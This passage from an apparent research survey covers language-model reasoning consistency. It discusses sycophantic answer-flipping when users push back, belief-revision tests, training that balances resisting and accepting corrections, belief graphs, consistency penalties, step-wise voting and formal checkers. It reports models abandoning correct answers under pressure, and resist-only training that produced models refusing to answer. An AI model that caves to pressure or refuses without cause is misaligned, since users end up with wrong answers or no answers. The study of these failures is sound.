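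A language model judged what each reasoning chain concluded. An independent judge, GPT-4o, agreed on 86 of 100 disputed cases and found no clear conclusion in 13, so the labels overstate how firm some of the reasoning was. Evidence from models other than Qwen3 is also limited. GPT-OSS-20B showed the same pattern, but it gave in only 14 times on one collection and 17 times on the other.

### Changes of mind that have a reason

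"Are you sure?" contains no evidence, so a repair after it has to come from the model's own further thinking. Other tests supply new information that sometimes calls for a different conclusion and sometimes doesn't. Wilie, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2024), in *Belief Revision*, built such a test, called Belief-R. One problem begins with two premises:

- If she has an essay to finish, she will study late in the library.
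- She has an essay to finish.

The model should conclude that she will study late in the library. It is then given a third premise. If that premise is "If the library stays open, she will study late in the library", the model should change its answer to "She may or may not", because the library might be closed. If it is "If she has some textbooks to read, she will study late in the library", the model should keep its conclusion, because textbooks are just another reason to go.

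The researchers averaged each model's accuracy on the two kinds of problem. The best of about 30 models scored around 50%, and models that did well on one kind usually did badly on the other. A model that never changed its conclusion would also score 50%, since it would get all the problems of one kind right and all of the other kind wrong.

But the answer key is disputable. In classical logic, the original conclusion still follows by modus ponens after the premise about the library is added, and the researchers asked the models what "necessarily" followed. A model that applied the rule strictly would fail every problem that called for a change. The key reflects the judgment of human annotators, who treated a closed library as an exception, and the researchers kept only problems on which at least four of five agreed. The models tested are also old, and none are reasoning models.

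Dhanda (2026), in *DeltaLogic*, avoids much of this difficulty by editing the premises. An edit might add a fact that defeats the conclusion, remove a fact the conclusion depended on, or add an irrelevant fact. When Qwen3-4B had been right at first and should have changed its conclusion after an edit, it kept the outdated one 60% of the time. It never changed a correct conclusion because of an irrelevant fact. Phi-4-mini, a model of similar size, kept only 20% of its outdated conclusions but changed 10% of those it should have kept. These rates come from 20 problems per model, and the models could not write out their reasoning.

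Qwen3-4B therefore abandons some right answers when a user merely objects, yet keeps conclusions after their support is gone. The same model can be too yielding in one setting and too stubborn in another.

### Training for both

A model trained only to resist persuasion may learn never to change its answer. Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) tested this in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*. They had two small models debate trivia questions and generated several possible replies at each turn. A reply scored points if it gave the right answer or led to right answers later in the debate. The researchers then trained models to prefer the higher-scoring replies.

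One version learned only from cases where it should resist, another only from cases where it should accept a correction, and a third from equal numbers of both. The table shows the results, in percent, for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on new debates.

| Training | Right answer kept | Right correction accepted | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5 | 61.5 | 58.0 |
| Accept only | 41.7 | 66.2 | 54.0 |
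| Resist only | 50.7 | 13.7 | 32.2 |
| Both | 80.4 | 68.7 | 74.6 |

Training the model both to resist challenges and to accept corrections improved both abilities. Training it only to resist almost eliminated its ability to accept corrections. It also didn't help the model keep right answers, because some training runs produced a model that refused to answer. The expected pattern is clearer in the smaller Llama model, where resist-only training raised the share of right answers it kept from 27% to 55% and cut the share of corrections it accepted from 59% to 19%.

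The balanced model also stayed accurate when asked "Are you sure?" Before training, the question lowered the large Llama model's accuracy from 73.1% to 40.1%. After balanced training, accuracy was 73.2% before the question and 73.4% after it. The researchers say this eliminates flip-flopping, but accuracy would also hold steady if the model changed right answers to wrong ones as often as it corrected wrong ones.

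To find out what made the balanced model change its mind, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues tried to predict its choices in the debates. The probabilities the model assigned to its own answer and to the alternative were almost enough to predict them. How confident either speaker sounded made no significant difference. Relying on these probabilities is sensible for trivia, provided they are informative.

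*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) reports less encouraging, more recent results from training four small models on four sets of questions. In one condition, the user suggested a wrong answer and asked whether the model was sure. In another, the model received a reference note with evidence for the right answer. Training a Llama model to withstand pressure lowered the rate at which it gave in on a fact-checking set by 32.9 percentage points, but also lowered the rate at which it corrected its errors from evidence by 53.7 points.

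Training on both kinds of case helped, but the trade-off remained in 7 of the 16 combinations of model and question set. On questions about little-known people and things, the same Llama model caved 46.9 points less and corrected itself 13.5 points more. Mohsin (2026), in *Pressure, What Pressure?*, blames the usual practice of combining both failures into one reward. He uses separate rewards for resisting pressure and responding to evidence, and reports less sycophancy in all five models he tested.

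### Where the trade-off comes from

A model can have both a low cave rate and a high correction rate, because the first is measured on right answers and the second on wrong ones. If a model could always tell right answers from wrong ones, its cave rate would be 0% and its correction rate would be as high as its knowledge allowed. A model that cannot tell them apart can only become more or less willing to change both. A fallible reasoner therefore faces some trade-off, but its size depends on how well the reasoner can judge its own answers.

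Lee's steering experiment shows how much this judgment can matter. When he pushed Qwen3-4B towards keeping its first answer only if a classifier predicted that the answer was right, accuracy rose by at most 0.4 points. When he used the answer key instead, it rose by 6.9 points. The classifier's gain was small even though, given one right and one wrong answer, it would rate the right one higher about 81% of the time. In the study of large reasoning models, the corresponding figure for the model's own confidence was only 57%, and its confidence was almost always close to 93%.

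Short replies make the problem worse because a model that can't finish working through a question has less to base its judgment on. They explain much of the apparent trade-off in Lee's small models, but not why Claude 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1 gave in so often, or why Qwen3-32B's answers contradicted its own completed reasoning. One-sided training is a more likely cause in those cases. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes how training on human preferences can increase sycophancy when imperfect feedback favours agreement over accuracy.

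However, models evidently give way partly because they treat the user's opinion as evidence and give it too much weight, not only to please the user. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) tested four recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* A user's wrong suggestion swayed the models about as much when they were told that only an independent grader would see the answer. The models also followed a source more often when the prompt described it as more accurate in the past, and when they changed an answer, they tended to side with a trustworthy source over the user.

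This helps explain why a crude remedy for sycophancy causes stubbornness. Sonnet 5 adopted a user's suggestion 78% of the time and a credible source's 98% of the time. For Opus 5, the figures were 21% and 27%, so it is much harder to mislead but also seems harder to correct. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that this difference may be partly because Opus 5 is more certain of what it knows. But when instructions warned a model only about deferring to users, it also became less willing to follow reliable sources. A difference in knowledge cannot explain that change, because the model was the same.

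## Ways to make reasoning more consistent, and what they cost

Training a model to keep its answers when challenged can also make it resist valid corrections, and other ways to reduce inconsistency have side effects too. A developer can edit the model's answers, change its weights, use voting at each step, or test its work with a separate program (an external checker).

### Changing the cheapest beliefs

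One approach edits a model's answers without changing the model. *BeliefBank* (2021) stored each of a model's beliefs as a sentence, a label of true or false, and a weight for the belief's strength, such as "a poodle is a dog", true, 0.9. People had to write the rules that linked the beliefs. In *Language Models with Rationality*, Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2023) got the model to supply the rules as well. They counted a statement as a model's belief if the model answered "yes" when asked whether the statement was true.

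Their program turns each option of a multiple-choice question into a statement. It prompts the model for reasons why the statement might be true, checks whether the model rates those reasons as true, and then prompts for reasons for the reasons. It also adds the negation of every statement. This produces a belief graph, a network of statements and rules, each with a confidence score. A solver then looks for the way to remove the conflicts that minimizes the model's total confidence in the beliefs changed and the rules broken.

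Suppose a model accepts that whales are mammals (confidence 0.95), that all mammals have hair (0.8), and that whales do not have hair (0.6). It also accepts the rule that the first two statements together imply that whales have hair (0.9). Rejecting any one of these four statements would remove the conflict.

| Change | Cost |
|---|---|
| Accept that whales have hair | 0.60 |
| Deny that all mammals have hair | 0.80 |
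| Break the rule | 0.90 |
| Deny that whales are mammals | 0.95 |

The solver chooses the repair that overrides the least confidence, so its results are only as reliable as the model's confidence scores. It accepts that whales have hair, which is correct because they have a few. But if the general belief were "All mammals live on land", it would also accept that whales live on land.

Kassner and colleagues measured how often the system accepted a rule's conclusion when it accepted the premises. On three sets of questions, this rose from 86–88% to about 96%, so the repair removed at least about two-thirds of the violations. But accuracy never changed by more than one percentage point. Of 50 wrong answers the researchers examined, about 30% involved a missing rule and another 30% involved false beliefs that the solver had failed to correct. In one case, the model correctly denied that river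 deltas could always provide fresh water. But it also strongly believed that deltas are reservoirs and that reservoirs could always provide fresh water, so the solver replaced the correct belief with a false one.

The graphs averaged over 350 nodes per question, and the program had to query the model about every statement. It also built a new graph for each question and left the model's weights unchanged, so answers to different questions could still contradict each other. Kassner and colleagues suggest keeping one graph across many questions. They tested only one model, which has 11 billion parameters and is now very old.

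### Straightening out an order

Lin and colleagues tried two repairs for the loops they found among dates and places. Their graph method arranges the items in a line and reverses the arrows that point backwards. Their energy method gives each item i a position xᵢ on a line. Every answer of the form "i comes before j" then adds

penalty = max(0, 1 + xᵢ − xⱼ)

The penalty is zero if i is at least one unit before j, and it grows as i moves further to the wrong side. A program shifts the positions little by little to reduce the total penalty. The final order cannot contain a loop, because the items are ordered by their positions on a line.

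This doesn't always reveal which answer was wrong. If a model's only answers are that A comes before B, B before C and C before A, the total penalty is at least 3 for any positions, and several orders reach that minimum. Only comparisons with other items can break the tie, and most of them have to be right. Lin and colleagues checked this by randomly reversing some true comparisons between US states. The energy method recovered almost the whole order when they reversed only a few, but its errors grew roughly in proportion to the number reversed.

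Random errors are also easier to detect than systematic ones. Many of the models confused east and west when the longitudes were negative, as they are in the United States. A model that makes this mistake every time produces no loops, because its answers form a consistent mirror image of the map. Lin and colleagues point out that a model could be consistent while placing every country at the North Pole.

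### Penalising broken rules in training

Calanzone, Teso and Vergari (2025), in *Logically Consistent Language Models via Neuro-Symbolic Integration*, changed the weights instead. Their training adds a penalty that depends on how likely the model's answers are to satisfy a rule:

penalty = −ln(probability that the rule holds)

Suppose the rule is "If a daffodil is a flower, it is mortal," and the model gives a 90% probability to "yes" when asked whether a daffodil is a flower, but only 30% when asked whether it is mortal. The method treats the two answers as independent, so the probability that they break the rule (the daffodil is a flower but not mortal) is 0.9 × 0.7, or 63%. The rule therefore holds with a probability of 37%, which gives a penalty of about 1. If training raises the 30% to 95%, the penalty drops to about 0.05.

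However, the penalty would drop just as much if the model stopped believing that a daffodil is a flower. A model that answers "no" to everything never breaks an if-then rule of this kind. The researchers therefore combined the rules with known facts and a requirement that a statement and its negation get opposite answers. The table shows results for Llama-2 models on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is best. The average also includes three other measures of consistency.

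| Model and training | Facts | If-then rules | Negation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters, no extra training | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.41 |
| 70 billion parameters, no extra training | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.55 |
| 7 billion, ordinary training on facts | 0.21 | 0.76 | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| 7 billion, penalty for negation only | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| 7 billion, penalty for if-then rules only | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.66 |
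| 7 billion, all penalties together | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.80 |

Training on all the constraints together nearly doubled the small model's average score, putting it well above a model ten times its size. But training on if-then rules alone produced a model that gave the same answer to a statement and its negation 99% of the time. This model behaved as if it ignored the word "not". It probably wasn't answering "yes" to everything, because it scored 0.98 on facts. Training on negation alone made the model worse at if-then rules.

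A model can also appear consistent by giving almost every statement the same answer. About 90% of the statements in the training data were false, and a smaller model given ordinary training on some of the facts learned to call almost everything false. It scored 0.72 for consistency with if-then rules but only 0.03 on facts. Similarly, the small judge model learned to call nearly every response a violation. A tester can catch such models by including facts with known answers, or by asking about both a statement and its negation.

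As with training against traps, it matters whether the gains carry over to new cases. Calanzone and colleagues took models trained on one collection of facts and tested them on if-then rules from another, some of which formed chains of several steps. The models trained on if-then rules, alone or with negation, stayed more consistent than the original model. In a separate test, they trained a model on the properties of six broad categories, such as dogs and boats, and asked about 432 narrower ones. The average score rose from 0.53 to 0.65, but the score for contrapositives fell from 0.84 to 0.59. So the training carries over to new rules of the same form, but it can make a model less consistent on other forms.

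The method also beat an external solver called ConCoRD. *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025) explains that ConCoRD collects several candidate answers to each question and uses a judgment of which answers imply one another to constrain the choice. On if-then rules, ConCoRD scored 0.91, while a model trained with the penalty scored 0.99 and took about a third less time, not counting training. The fully trained 7-billion-parameter model became somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text, with its perplexity (a measure of prediction error) rising from 52 to 62, although the researchers conclude that their training doesn't harm fluency.

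Later results suggest that such a penalty helps most where the rules are restrictive. *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* (2026) used one to train neural networks on 18 tasks. Even with correct rules, the penalty raised the average score by at most 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. On sudoku, where a network trained without the rules satisfied them 11% of the time, the gain was 0.11 to 0.15.

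### Voting on each step

Majority voting can make long tasks much more reliable if errors are independent. Suppose a model makes a mistake in one step out of 10,000. With one attempt per step, it would almost certainly fail a task of about a million steps. If it attempts each step three times and keeps the most common answer, the vote fails only if at least two attempts are wrong, which happens about 3 times in 100 million. The model then completes the whole task about 97% of the time.

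Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, put this to the test on the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They split the task into single moves and made a separate call to the model for each one. Every prompt contained the strategy, the previous move and the current position, and the model had to return the next move and the new position. The program repeated each call until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. If each call is right with probability p, and there is only one plausible wrong answer, the right answer gets k votes ahead first with probability

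1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

The lead needed for a million steps grows slowly as the model gets worse.

| Errors per call | Lead required | Chance that all 1,048,575 moves are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3 votes | 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 4 votes | 99% |
| 1 in 10 | 8 votes | 98% |

The system completed the puzzle without error using GPT-4.1-mini, a small model that does not reason before answering. Reasoning models of the same year had failed at eight or nine disks when they had to write out the whole solution. Splitting the task was essential. Voting on complete solutions would fail because nearly every attempt would contain a mistake and hardly any two would match.

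However, the errors were not fully independent. Replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly one time in ten, while shorter replies were wrong about one time in 1,000, and mistakes recurred at certain steps. The program therefore discarded any reply that was too long or broke the required format, on the theory that a model that has gone wrong in one way has probably gone wrong in others. Even with this filter, one move took 18 rounds of voting.

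The experiment shows that a model can carry out a very long procedure reliably with enough outside help. It doesn't show that the model could have found the procedure itself, since the researchers supplied the strategy and divided the task into steps. They also used at least three model calls per move, or more than three million calls in total.

### When the votes agree on a mistake

Voting lowers accuracy if a model gets a step wrong more often than right. Suppose it gives the same wrong answer 60% of the time. A vote of three is then wrong 65% of the time, and a vote of 101 is wrong 98% of the time.

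*LEAD* found steps like this in Checker Jumping, a puzzle in which red and blue pieces swap sides. Most moves were easy for o4-mini, but it got a few wrong more than half the time. With 11 pieces of each colour, voting on every move raised its success rate from 14% to 76%. With 12 of each, its success rate with voting was only 16%, although the solution takes 168 moves. The Tower of Hanoi has no such hard steps for o4-mini, at least up to 12 disks, which helps explain why a similar vote could work over a million moves there.

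When repeated attempts at a move disagree, *LEAD* has the model look ahead by predicting the next eight moves from both the current position and the previous one. The program discards predictions that conflict with moves it has already accepted, then takes a vote among the rest. This works because a model that fails at a hard move when it starts there may get it right when it starts from an earlier position. The success rate with 12 pieces rose to 56%, but an average solution used 5.6 million tokens, compared with 1.3 million for simple voting and 0.4 million without voting.

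Different models also found different moves hard, so a mixed group might share fewer mistakes. *LEAD* raises this possibility but does not test it.

Voting also doesn't make answers to different questions agree. Arcuschin and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether an Indian river is south of an Argentine salt flat, and whether the salt flat is south of the river. It usually answered "no" to both. A majority vote over many answers to each question would almost always return "no" to both, making the contradiction more frequent.

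### Checking the work from outside

A shared mistake can win any number of votes, but it can't get past a program that tests for it. In Checker Jumping, o4-mini's main error on the hardest moves was to lose a red piece from a long row, and GPT-5.2's was to add an extra blue one. A short program that counted the pieces would reject both. If the model still got the move right in 40% of attempts and made no other kind of error, it would need only two or three attempts on average to produce a position that passed. (The experiments in *LEAD* deliberately ruled out such tools, because they were meant to measure what the models could do alone.)

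More general checkers exist for logic and mathematics. A logic solver works out whether statements in a formal language can all be true together, or whether a conclusion follows from them. A proof assistant, such as Lean, checks every step of a formal proof against fixed rules of inference. If it accepts the proof and has no bugs, the conclusion follows from the formal premises, even if the proof is long and the model that wrote it is unreliable.

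That guarantee doesn't cover the translation into formal language. Suppose a model turns "If it rains, the ground gets wet" into "If the ground is wet, it is raining." A solver will correctly derive rain from wet ground, even though drawing that conclusion from the original sentence is the fallacy of affirming the consequent. A formal statement can also be trivially true. For example, a proof assistant will accept a proof that every even prime greater than 2 is a perfect square, because there are no even primes greater than 2.

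The checker also can't test whether the premises are true of the world, and it doesn't find proofs itself. Other programs can search for proofs, but failing to find one doesn't show that none exists.

In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many came with formal proofs in Lean, and the company warned that results it had not formalised could contain errors. When a result has a formal proof, a mathematician can concentrate on whether the definitions and the final statement express the intended claim, instead of also having to check every step of the argument.

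### Comparing the costs

| Repair | Extra computing | Where it applies | How it could abstain | How to revise the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief graph | Hundreds of queries per question, plus a solver | Statements a model can label true or false | When two repairs cost almost the same | Add the new fact and solve again |
| Training on rules | One training run | Rules known in advance, and some similar ones | Only if the training includes abstention | Retrain the model |
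| Voting on steps | Several calls per step | Tasks that split into small steps with clear answers | When no answer gets far enough ahead | Go back to the wrong step and redo the rest |
| External checker | Translation and the search for a proof | Questions that someone can state formally | When the search runs out of time | Change the premises and check again |

These systems made little use of abstention. The belief-graph program had to accept at least one of the answer options, even if the case for every option was weak. When Calanzone and colleagues compared their method with ConCoRD, they counted any invalid reply as "false". Forcing an answer makes scoring easier, but it hides the cases where the evidence for two repairs is nearly equal, which are the ones a user would most want to know about.

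Voting on single steps is easy to supervise, but each call receives only the current position. Once the program has accepted a wrong move, later calls have no record that would reveal it. Meyerson and colleagues' system had no way to recover from an error, so they had to aim for none at all.

Training on rules carries the greatest risk to flexibility. Calanzone and colleagues hope that a model trained on the rule "If an albatross is a bird, it can fly" will infer that a cockerel can fly too. The same generalisation would give the wrong answer for a penguin, and a developer would have to retrain the model to correct it. A belief graph handles exceptions better because the solver can break a rule if the beliefs against it are strong enough, as it did with a bad rule in some of the cases that Kassner and colleagues describe. A proof assistant never breaks a rule, so whoever writes the premises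 has to include exceptions such as penguins.
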